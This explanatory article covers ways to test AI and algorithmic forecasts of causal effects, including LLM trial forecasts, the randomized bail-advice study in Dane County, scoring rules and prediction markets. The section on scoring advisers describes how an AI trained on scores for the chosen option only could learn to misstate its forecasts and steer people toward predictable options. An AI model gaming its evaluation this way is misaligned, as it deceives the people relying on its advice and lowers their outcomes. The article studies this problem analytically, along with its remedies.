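The correction subtracts 0.0091 from every row, which improves Astra's relative position. Its error was 43% below that of the other papers' mean before the correction and 55% below it afterwards. The last row also gives the size of the effects, because the error of a zero forecast is the effect itself. Taking square roots gives a typical effect of about 0.20 SD and a typical error of about 0.12 SD for Astra's forecasts. Astra's forecasts were clearly informative about these treatments, but a decision that depends on whether an effect is 0.10 or 0.20 SD would still need a trial.

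The correction fails if the model has seen the result. A model that repeats the published number has a squared error of zero, so subtracting SE² makes its estimated error negative. The correction also doesn't remove bias in the trial itself, such as bias caused by participants dropping out.

### Simulating the participants

Researchers can have a model simulate participants' answers instead of asking it for the effect directly. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues did this for 70 preregistered survey experiments in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026). The experiments covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants, with nationally representative samples in the United States. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a person, the message shown to participants in one condition and the survey question, and it predicted the person's answer.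 The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions.

GPT-4's predictions were strongly correlated with the real effects and about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory of the papers can't explain all of it. The correlations were lower for a second set of studies, made up of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments side by side) with 606 effects, but were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. According to Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

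GPT-4 also systematically exaggerated the effects; Bickley puts its predictions at around twice the real size. Predictions can have this error and still correlate perfectly with the true effects. Suppose three messages have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but each prediction is off by the size of the effect, so the squared error is the same as for predicting zero every time. Someone could still use these predictions to pick the best message, but could be badly misled about whether any of the messages was worth its cost.

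The exaggeration has led some researchers to propose using simulations only to rank treatments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cautions that such rankings are coarser than they look, and that researchers can measure how much coarser only by comparing them with human data. Halving every prediction would also help, but researchers know to do this only because they have the real results for these experiments. The right factor may differ for another subject or model.

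### Realistic answers and wrong effects

When no trial exists, researchers often validate a simulation by its realism, or how closely its answers resemble those of real people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments*, tested whether more realistic simulations estimate treatment effects more accurately. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do a task that led to tree planting, all on scales from 0 to 100.

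| Method | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regression models | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models were almost as realistic as the regressions but had about twice the error on effects. The regressions had a large advantage because Li and Ji fitted them to real answers from every condition, including the treated ones, and nobody has such data for an untested treatment. The comparison therefore shows that two methods can look similarly realistic and differ greatly on effects, but not that regression would forecast a new trial better.

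Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic results usually made estimates of the effect worse. Li and Ji compared prompts on people from the control group, as a researcher would have to do before running a trial. The most realistic results came from showing the model the real answers of six similar people, but this prompt increased the error in the effect for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of effects on tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which made the model reason from a person's values to beliefs and then to behavior, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but choosing prompts by realism would not have consistently picked it.

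Arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 without a message and 62 with it, so the true effect is 2 points:

| Simulation | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Simulation A | 62 | 60 | −2 |
| Simulation B | 50 | 52 | 2 |

Simulation A is within 2 points of reality in both conditions but gets the direction of the effect wrong. Simulation B is off by 10 points in both but gets the effect exactly right. The error in the effect equals the error with the message minus the error without it, so equal errors cancel and errors in opposite directions add up. Being close to reality in each condition guarantees an accurate estimate of the effect only when the errors are much smaller than the effect, and real effects are often only a few points.

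Errors may not cancel, because a simulated person can change between conditions. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a model that plays a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. The model may simulate a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. Any difference in satisfaction then mixes the effect of the coach with the difference between the two men. The kidney stone records were confounded in the same way, because the two operations had treated different patients.

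Lin, Yun and colleagues propose asking the simulated people about traits that the treatment can't change, such as race. If the answers differ between conditions, the model has changed the people along with the treatment. Adding relevant details to each description can reduce the problem, but less relevant details sometimes made it worse.

Li and Ji also found that the models linked attitudes to behavior too strongly. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and the tree-planting task was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt that had the model reason from values, even though that prompt produced the most accurate effects overall.

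These models were small and already old in 2026, and all the topics were about climate. Two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants, also showed no consistent relationship between realism and the accuracy of the effects. Larger models may do better, but someone would have to check their effects to find out. Vivalt's test avoids this problem by scoring predictions of the effect itself against a measured effect.

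### Results that the model may already know

Leakage, the presence of the answer in a model's training data or prompt, is a particular danger with trials because economists discuss their findings long before publishing them. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and found results in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and a program report. She excluded any paper with a possible disclosure, even of a single outcome. The models also had to flag any result they recalled. They flagged results from some of the excluded papers but from none of the 39 that remained.

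Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half of the sample, assuming that leaked results would produce unusually small errors. The models still beat the mean of the other papers on the remaining papers. This is good evidence that a few fully memorized results don't explain the models' advantage, but weaker evidence against faint traces of many results. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why small leaks matter. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way toward the truth, the squared error falls by a fraction w(2 − w). For example, if the forecast without the leak would have been 0.10 and the result is 0.30, the squared error would have been 0.04. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway, to 0.20, cuts the squared error by three quarters, to 0.01, but the forecast still misses by enough to look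 as if nothing leaked.

A common test for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared five leading models' scores on older and newer questions, all of which resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because models know more about the world near their cutoff than about later months. A drop in accuracy over time therefore doesn't prove leakage, and Zhang and Stadie also prove that the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out. Researchers can test for recall more directly by disguising the data of an old trial so that a model can't recognize it.

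Vivalt's rule depends on when results became public, but a model's cutoff date is only a rough guide to what it has learned. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting by AI agents, is stricter and excludes any question that opened before the model's cutoff. This rule would probably exclude many of Vivalt's trials, since researchers usually register and run a trial well before they release a paper about it.

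The plans can also contain part of the answer. Five of the 39 included findings from small pilot studies. One, for a study of nursing home admissions, reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in three kinds of response. In Astra's sample, three papers with pilot findings supplied 611 of the 862 questions. Without them, Astra's mean squared error was 0.023, against 0.038 for the mean of the other papers, so the pilots don't explain its success. A human forecaster could have used the pilots too, but extending a pilot result requires less knowledge of causes than forecasting from a description.

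### Which questions get a trial

An AI's good forecasts of trial results are useful mainly if they justify trusting it on questions that no trial will answer. That trust is justified only if the questions with trials resemble the ones without, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

Researchers can randomize only what they can afford and are allowed to assign, which includes text messages, tutoring and cash but not wars or constitutions. Ravallion (2020), in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?*, argues that insisting on randomized trials makes the policies that get evaluated unrepresentative. Treatments that fit into a trial also tend to resemble ones that researchers have tried before, which gives a model earlier results to generalize from. Someone who asks what would have happened if a country had not joined a currency union has only a few loosely similar cases to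 draw on.

Even when trials are registered, many of their results never appear. Hoces de la Guardia (2024) presented initial findings from a project on the American Economic Association's registry. On average, 58.4% of a study's hypotheses had no available result. Slow publication is unlikely to be the main cause, because the project examined hypotheses eight to nine years after registration, according to a 2026 description by BITSS, a research transparency group. If researchers tend to leave out disappointing findings, a model that tends to predict that treatments work will score better on the published results than it would on all of them.

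Vivalt's sample also favors studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. A person who asks an AI about a decision usually supplies a few sentences, not a protocol that specifies the treatment, the participants and how to measure the outcome.

There is still some reason for optimism, because the papers covered subjects as different as patent drafting, HIV medication, food waste and school phone bans, so the models weren't relying on knowledge of one narrow field. Researchers could learn more by grouping such questions by how unusual the treatment is, then checking whether accuracy falls for the more unusual ones and whether the intervals widen enough to compensate. If the intervals kept their coverage for the most unusual treatments tested, it would be more reasonable to rely on them for treatments slightly more unusual than those.

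Trial results can check forecasts of average effects but not of effects on individuals, however many trials are run. Vivalt's questions about subgroups also asked for averages, only over smaller groups. In the example of the four patients, an AI that believed the wrong table of the two possible ones would forecast the trial perfectly but be wrong about what the drug had done to Cleo.

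## A bail court where the algorithm's advice was shown at random

Researchers can test an AI's forecasts against trials only when the action can be randomized. In many settings the law requires a person to make the decision, but researchers can still randomize whether that person sees an AI's advice. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this for two and a half years with an algorithm that predicts how people will behave if released before trial. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the results to test whether the advice made a judge's decisions more accurate, which they could do without knowing how often the judge was wrong.

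### The judge's choice and the score

A person in custody after an arrest in Dane County soon has a first appearance hearing before a judge (locally called a commissioner). The judge can grant a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or set cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free. The judge has to weigh the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime against the harm of needlessly jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. The decision doesn't entirely determine who goes free, because some people pay their bail, and some with signature bonds stay in jail at the request of another authority, such as immigration.

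The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates these risks from a person's age, current charge and criminal history, without using race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. The scores can be calculated by hand. In an example from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2025), a talk about the same research, a 21-year-old gets 2 points for age, 3 for another pending charge and 1 for an earlier misdemeanor conviction. The total of 6 points converts to a score of 4 for new criminal activity. A second formula combines the scores with local policy and recommends a signature bond or cash bail. The PSA is much cruder than a language model, but its recommendation depends on the same kind of claim, about what someone would do after release.

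*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county randomized the advice. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number was next. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or past.

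The county randomized cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and planned to follow each person for two years. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from the first 12 months of cases, with 12 months of follow-up. They kept only each person's first arrest in the study, which left 1,891 cases, 948 with the printout and 943 without. Their main outcome was new criminal activity, which the county recorded as a new arrest or citation ("a new arrest" below).

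### Outcomes that the decision hides

Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision right or wrong according to Y(0), which here means whether the person would have a new arrest after a signature bond. There are four possibilities:

| | Signature bond | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay arrest-free on a signature bond | Correct release | Needless bail |
| Would have a new arrest on a signature bond | Failed release | Justified bail |

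The court's records show which releases were correct and which failed, but not which bail decisions were needless, because nobody saw what the people given bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision being evaluated determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Filling the gap with released people who have similar records can give the wrong answer. Suppose the judge releases people with long records only when they have a steady job and a family nearby. Few of those released are arrested again, so people with long records would look safe to release. But the people who got cash bail had the same records without the jobs or families. This is confounding again, and the researchers can't correct for it because they never saw everything the judge saw.

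Comparing total arrests between the two groups of cases doesn't measure accuracy either. If cash bail had no effect on anyone's behavior, the two groups would have equally many new arrests even if the judge made much better decisions when shown the advice.

### Comparing errors without counting them

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating only the difference between the judge's errors with and without advice. Let C be the share of cases that are correct releases, B the share that are needless bail and F the share that are failed releases. The subscript 1 marks cases with advice, and 0 marks cases without it.

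Everyone who would stay arrest-free on a signature bond gets either a signature bond or cash bail, so C + B is the total share of such people. Nobody knows that share. But random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance:

C₁ + B₁ = C₀ + B₀

Rearranging gives the effect of the advice on needless bail:

B₁ − B₀ = −(C₁ − C₀)

The right-hand side contains only correct releases, which the court can count. The court can also count failed releases, so the effect of the advice on all errors can be calculated as (F₁ − F₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

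This invented example has 100 cases in each group. The court would see the first three rows, and the rest depend on how many of the 100 would stay arrest-free on a signature bond.

| | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct releases | 55 | 57 | +2 |
| Failed releases | 15 | 11 | −4 |
| Cash bail | 30 | 32 | +2 |
| Needless bail, if 60 would stay arrest-free | 5 | 3 | −2 |
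| All errors, if 60 would stay arrest-free | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Needless bail, if 80 would stay arrest-free | 25 | 23 | −2 |
| All errors, if 80 would stay arrest-free | 40 | 34 | −6 |

The judge without advice might be wrong in 20 cases or in 40, and the records don't show which. The advice prevents six errors either way. The judge set cash bail more often with the advice, but the extra bail went to people who would otherwise have been arrested again.

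The calculation requires the advice to affect people's behavior only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Dane County may not have met this condition fully. MDRC (2023), a research organization that later studied the county's pretrial services, notes that caseworkers also had the scores, but only for cases in the advised group. If they used the scores to supervise some released people more closely and so prevented two arrests per 100 cases, C₁ would rise by two and F₁ would fall by two. The formula would show four fewer errors per 100 cases, even though the judge's decisions hadn't changed. Imai and colleagues raise a similar concern about release conditions such as monitoring, which the judge could also adjust after seeing the score.

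Some other departures from secrecy matter less. Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) reports that prosecutors and defense lawyers also received the printouts. If the lawyers only used them to argue for or against bail, the effect still came through the judge's decision. The county also told defendants about the study, but that would not by itself have revealed their scores.

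The advice in one case must also not affect decisions in others. A judge who learned from the printouts which histories are risky could use that knowledge in odd-numbered cases, which would hide some of the advice's benefit. Imai and colleagues looked for such carry-over, and their results were consistent with there being none.

### What the advice changed

The advice influenced the judge's decisions. They differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the advice and 24.5% with it, a fall of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 9.7). Both groups received 705 signature bonds, so the advice mainly changed who got them.

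It did not measurably improve the choice. Shin, in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gives the estimates and standard errors behind these figures, in percentage points of all cases:

| Change when the judge saw the advice | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed releases | +1.8 | −1.8 to +5.4 |
| Needless bail | +2.4 | −1.9 to +6.7 |
| All errors | +4.2 | −2.8 to +11.2 |

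All three intervals include zero. Given these intervals, the advice probably prevented no more than about three errors per 100 cases, but it could have caused as many as eleven. The two kinds of error rise together because the judge released nearly the same share of people in each group. An extra failed release therefore takes the place of a correct one, and someone who would have stayed arrest-free gets cash bail.

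The direction of the estimate is unreliable, because an ordinary data update was enough to reverse it. Imai and colleagues had analyzed a slightly older version of the same data, in which 202 of the 705 people released with advice had a new arrest, compared with 211 of the 705 released without it. The same formula applied to those counts suggests that the advice reduced errors by about 1.7 points.

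Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a simple rule for when to show the judge the PSA. The best one they found showed it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence warning was on. This lowered the estimated error rate by just 1 percentage point compared with never showing it, and they measured that gain on the same cases they used to choose the rule, which tends to exaggerate it.

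The complete trial produced similar changes in decisions. In Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, people with a crime score of 5 got signature bonds in 45% of cases with advice and 58% without. But across all scores, the two groups didn't differ significantly in new arrests (28% with advice, 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

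Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons: the PSA separated risky from safe people poorly in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to deter few people. They estimated that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that is right, total arrests could not have changed much however well the judge used the advice. We can therefore learn little about accuracy from the final arrest figures, and the interim comparison of errors is the more direct test.

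### The score and a language model acting alone

The trial had no group in which the PSA made the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions, because staff had calculated a recommendation for every case. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements affect the comparison.

If the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, the person's later behavior shows which of them was right. If the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, nobody can tell. Suppose that the judge without advice, in the invented example, disagreed with the PSA in 30 of the 100 cases:

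| Disagreement | Cases | What the court saw |
|---|---|---|
| PSA for bail, judge for signature bond | 20 | 15 arrest-free, 5 new arrests |
| PSA for signature bond, judge for bail | 10 | Nothing about behavior on a signature bond |

In the first row, following the PSA would have caused 15 cases of needless bail and prevented 5 failed releases, for a net 10 more errors. In the second row, it could have prevented or caused up to 10 errors. Altogether, the PSA alone would have made between 0 and 20 more errors than the judge. Only disagreements of the second kind widen this range, so it is narrow when the judge rarely sets bail against a recommendation to release.

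Randomization tightens the bounds further, because the judge released somewhat different people in the two groups. Suppose the PSA recommended a signature bond for 60 people in each group. Without advice, the judge released 50 of them, of whom 40 stayed arrest-free and 10 were arrested again. With advice, the judge released 52, of whom 44 stayed arrest-free and 8 were arrested again. Since the groups are alike, at least 44 of the 60 people in each would stay arrest-free if released, and at least 10 would be arrested again. That leaves 6 people unaccounted for instead of 10, and the range for the PSA's extra errors shrinks from 0–20 to 0–12.

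In the real data, the judge without advice set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 9.4% of cases. Combining the groups cut the uncertainty about each type of error to about 6 percentage points. Shin's estimates give these bounds on the PSA's errors minus the judge's, in points:

| | Compared with the judge without advice | Compared with the judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Failed releases | −4.0 to +2.0 | −5.8 to +0.2 |
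| Needless bail | +6.7 to +12.7 | +4.2 to +10.2 |
| All errors | +2.7 to +14.7 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

Sampling error adds uncertainty to both ends of each range. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have led to more needless bail than the judge. The difference in failed releases was not statistically significant. For all errors together, the PSA was significantly worse than the unadvised judge among non-white people, but not in the sample as a whole.

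Adding up errors treats a needless bail as being as bad as a failed release, and people disagree about that. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with different weights. If a needless bail counts w times as much as a failed release, the lower bound on the PSA's extra harm compared with the unadvised judge is −4.0 + 6.7w, which is above zero once w exceeds about 0.6. Allowing for sampling error, the judge was clearly better only when w was at least 1.78, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100. Someone who thinks a new crime is much worse than a needless bail therefore can't conclude from this trial that either the judge or the PSA should be preferred.

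The answer also depends on which outcome bail is meant to prevent. In a preprint with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge was clearly better once the weight reached 1.63 for missed court dates, but only 0.35 for new violent crime. Only about 5% of people had a new arrest for violence, so by that standard nearly all bail is needless and a harsh algorithm does badly.

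The same method works for any algorithm that can produce a recommendation for each old case. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, Meta's open language model from April 2024. They told the model to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked for a 0 or a 1 with an explanation. Llama 3's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have led to substantially more needless bail, overall and in every subgroup by race and gender. Its rate of failed releases was generally not significantly different from the judge's.

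That result is out of date because Llama 3 is far behind current models. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested it with only one prompt and without the police account or the lawyers' arguments, which the judge had. Someone could run a current model on the same 1,891 cases without another randomized trial. But the data have been public for years, so a newer model may have been trained on them, which could inflate its score.

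### How far the result reaches

In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) estimated that the interim data held roughly 20% of the information the trial would eventually produce, and thought it was too early for firm conclusions. Shin says the data are there to illustrate the method. The comparison of errors is therefore stronger evidence that the method works than it is evidence that the PSA doesn't work.

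The evidence also comes from a single court. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe one judge who decided both with and without advice, while Danser and colleagues refer to commissioners in the plural. Either way, very few people made the decisions, and another judge might have used the printout better or ignored it. Each county also sets its own formula for turning scores into recommendations. In Dane County the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, but that isn't true everywhere. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that if judges who seldom followed such recommendations did so more often, courts could release more people with no effect on public safety.

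The definition of an error uses only Y(0), the outcome on a signature bond, and ignores the outcome under cash bail. Cash bail therefore counts as justified whenever the person would have had a new arrest on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented it. If Danser and colleagues are right that bail changes the behavior of about one person in twenty, many of the decisions counted as justified did not prevent an arrest.

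Imai and colleagues had tried to use both potential outcomes. They divided people into safe cases, who would have no new arrest under either decision; risky cases, who would have one under both; and preventable cases, who would have one only if released. Ideally, advice would lead to more bail for the preventable cases and less for the safe ones. They could work out the direction of the advice's effect on each group by assuming that stricter decisions never cause an arrest. To estimate its size, they also had to assume that their records contained everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's behavior, which is doubtful because the judge had heard about jobs and families. They found little overall effect, with some signs that the advice made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores.

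The county randomized whether the judge saw the algorithm's advice, but the judge still decided bail. Each group's own error rate is therefore unknown, and so is what any particular person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. To find out how such people behave on signature bonds, a court would have to release some of them at random. Few courts would accept that, though randomizing the decision is practical where less is at stake.

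## Choosing at random so that advice about every option can be scored

When less is at stake than in a bail hearing, people can choose the action itself at random, at least occasionally, and see the outcomes of options they would otherwise never have tried. Advisers have a reason to give bad advice when their score depends only on the option their advice led to, and random choice removes that reason.

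### How scoring can reward bad advice

An adviser, human or AI, states the chance of success under options A and B. The principal, who has to decide, takes the option with the higher stated chance, sees whether it succeeds and gives that forecast a Brier score. Nobody scores the forecast for the other option. Suppose the adviser knows that the true chances are 0.6 for A and 0.05 for B, and wants the lowest expected loss.

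| Adviser's report | Option taken | Chance of success | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.6, B 0.05 (honest) | A | 60% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| A 0, B 0.05 | B | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |

Lying about A cuts the adviser's expected loss by four fifths, while the principal's chance of success falls from 60% to 5%. The adviser's record will look good, because the adviser said B would probably fail, and 19 times out of 20 it does. The principal doesn't try A, so no outcome contradicts the false statement about it. The Brier score rewards honesty about an event that the forecaster can't influence, but here the report determines which option the principal tries, and an almost certain failure is easier to forecast than a fairly likely success.

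An AI trained on such scores could learn to do this without any plan to deceive. Reports that steer people toward predictable options will score better than honest ones, so training will reinforce the steering.

### Dividing by the probability of the choice

The principal can fix this by giving every option some chance of being the one taken, then dividing the adviser's loss by the probability of the option that came up. Suppose the principal takes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If L(A) and L(B) are the expected Brier losses of the two forecasts, the adviser's expected loss is

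0.9 × L(A)/0.9 + 0.1 × L(B)/0.1 = L(A) + L(B).

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser gains nothing by changing them. Honest forecasts give an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. Reporting A as 0 raises L(A) to 0.6 and the total to 0.6475, even though the lie makes the principal more likely to take B. Each loss is smallest when its forecast is honest, so the adviser does best by forecasting both options honestly.

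*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant is unlikely to pick. But if every question has some chance of being picked, and the assistant divides the mark for the picked question by that chance, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded everything. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting.

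The method has two costs. The principal sometimes takes the worse option, and the adviser's score becomes much noisier. For the honest adviser in the example:

| Chance of taking B | Success rate | Loss if B is taken and succeeds | Variance of the loss | Decisions needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5% | 1.8 | 0.13 | 53 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 9.0 | 0.40 | 160 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 90 | 4.06 | 1,623 |

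When the principal takes B 10% of the time, its success rate falls by 5.5 percentage points. The variance is about eight times what it would be if the principal could see both outcomes of every decision and they were independent. If the principal takes B less often, it loses fewer successes per decision but needs more decisions to learn how good the adviser is. It loses about nine successes in total to reach the precision in the last column, whether it takes B 10% or 1% of the time.

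### What the theorems require

Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a principal who consults a single expert and never randomizes, where each option can turn out good or bad. They proved that no scoring rule can then make honesty about every option the expert's uniquely best report. A more modest goal is for the principal to choose the best option and get an honest forecast for that option alone. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that if the principal always takes the option that looks best, even this is impossible under a symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats good and bad outcomes alike, such as the Brier score. Rules that favor good outcomes can achieve the more modest goal.

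Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to any finite number of options and outcomes, and to markets with many experts. They proved that a principal can make honesty about every option uniquely best, regardless of how the decision is made, only if every option always has a positive probability of being chosen. This condition, called full support, is also sufficient, because the principal can divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. The best-looking option can have a probability as close to 1 as the principal likes. The principal can set the probabilities after reading the forecasts, as long as the experts believe that no option will get zero.

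When there is only one expert, a small exception allows some reports to rule out an option completely. But there is always another report arbitrarily close to such a report that gives every option a chance, and Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception has any practical use.

These results assume that experts care only about their expected score. An adviser who would earn a commission on option B has another reason to lie. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) adds payments to compensate such experts when the principal takes an action they like less. Experts who dislike risk also violate the assumption, since a rare loss of 90 may worry them more than its effect on their expected score justifies.

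Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, asked what a principal can learn from an expert while always following the expert's recommendation. Apart from forecasts of evidence the principal will see anyway, payments can give the expert a strict reason to be honest only about which option is best and its expected value to the principal. If the principal also rewards accuracy about anything else, such as how variable the result will be, the expert has a reason to recommend options with predictable results.

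The payments that work are equivalent to shares in the principal's project. In one version, the expert buys m shares for a total of m²/2, and each share pays 1 if the project succeeds. If the chance of success is q, the expected profit is mq − m²/2, which is largest when m = q. With option A, the expert buys 0.6 shares and expects a profit of 0.18. With B, the expert buys 0.05 shares and expects about 0.001. The expert therefore recommends A and reveals A's true chance of success, and the principal never has to take B. But the expert has no reason to be honest about B, so this method doesn't help someone who wants to know what would have happened under B.

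Without random choice, even finding out which of two advisers knows more can mean accepting worse results. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a decision maker and a rival adviser, such as a government and its opposition, where one side has all of the other's information and more. Observers see only the results of the decision maker's choices and use a scoring test, which scores each round and compares the averages. Some scoring test can identify the better-informed side if both announce their choices at the same time, but none can do so in general if one side reacts to the other, as oppositions usually do. Even with simultaneous choices, the test gives the decision maker a reason to choose what will score well over what will produce the best results. With two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more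 than half of the achievable welfare, and the decision maker could get half by flipping a coin.

### Prices in conditional markets

Some people hope to get causal advice from prediction markets, where the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens serves as an estimate of its probability. A conditional market cancels all bets unless a specified decision is made. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that organizations choose between options by comparing prices in these markets. Applied to government, the idea is called futarchy.

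Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that these prices estimate P(Y | x), the chance of an outcome given that someone makes the decision, whereas a person who is choosing needs P(Y | do(x)). In an invented example, a company's board may replace its chief executive. The board knows whether the company is healthy or troubled, but traders consider the two equally likely. Replacing the executive would raise the chance of a profit by 5 percentage points either way. The probability that the board will replace the executive is 10% if the company is healthy and 90% if it is troubled.

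| | Chance of profit if healthy | Chance of profit if troubled | Price in the conditional market | Chance of profit if a coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive replaced | 85% | 35% | 40¢ | 60% |
| Executive kept | 80% | 30% | 75¢ | 55% |

Replacement helps in both cases, but the prices make it look disastrous because traders correctly infer that the company is probably in trouble if the board replaces the executive. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) points out that this is the same problem as confounding in epidemiology, which also affected the kidney stone records.

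Prices can still be misleading if the market itself makes the decision. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, its contracts pay $1 for heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. If traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes, they should pay far more than 59 cents for it. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, it will get flipped and they will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, A will get flipped and they will get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders bid B's price well above A's until the truth came out, after which the prices were right.

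Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), replies that this bias arises when someone decides using information that arrived after traders set the price. Organizations can avoid this by letting insiders trade, announcing the moment of decision just beforehand, and treating "wait" as a separate option. These steps would help the invented company because board members' trades would reveal whether it was in trouble.

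But those steps don't stop the last trader from steering the decision. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a market gives a solar investment a 2/3 chance of profit and a wind investment a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3. Traders earn points for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the investment the company makes. If the trader corrects the solar forecast honestly, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company makes the worse investment, solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point.

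Random decisions solve both problems, and Hanson lists them as a remedy for the first. If a lottery with fixed odds occasionally makes the decision, and bets count only when it does, neither the board's private knowledge nor the traders' prices affect which bets count. In the invented company, the prices would be 60 and 55 cents.

### Random review of an AI agent's tool calls

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, used random choice and inverse-probability weighting to study when it helps to have a second model review an AI agent's call to a software tool before the call runs. Reviewing every call is expensive, so a company would want to review only those where the review makes a difference.

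In one of their tests, τ-bench Retail, an agent handles orders for simulated customers. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, such as canceling an order, the system recorded the proposal and then chose at random, with equal odds, whether to run the call directly or send it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for review. Luna could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The researchers then recorded whether the agent completed the task. They tested two agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, running each agent ten times on each of 228 tasks, for 2,280 runs per agent.

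Sawarni and colleagues call the effect of one review a "blip" and define it as

b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | H = h].

Here H is everything recorded before the random choice, Y(1) is the final outcome if the reviewer checks this call, and Y(0) is the final outcome if the call runs directly. A review can change everything the agent does afterwards, so the definition must also specify what happens at later calls. In one version, those calls are still reviewed at random, and in another they are not reviewed. The two effects can differ because a review helps less if a later one would have caught the same mistake.

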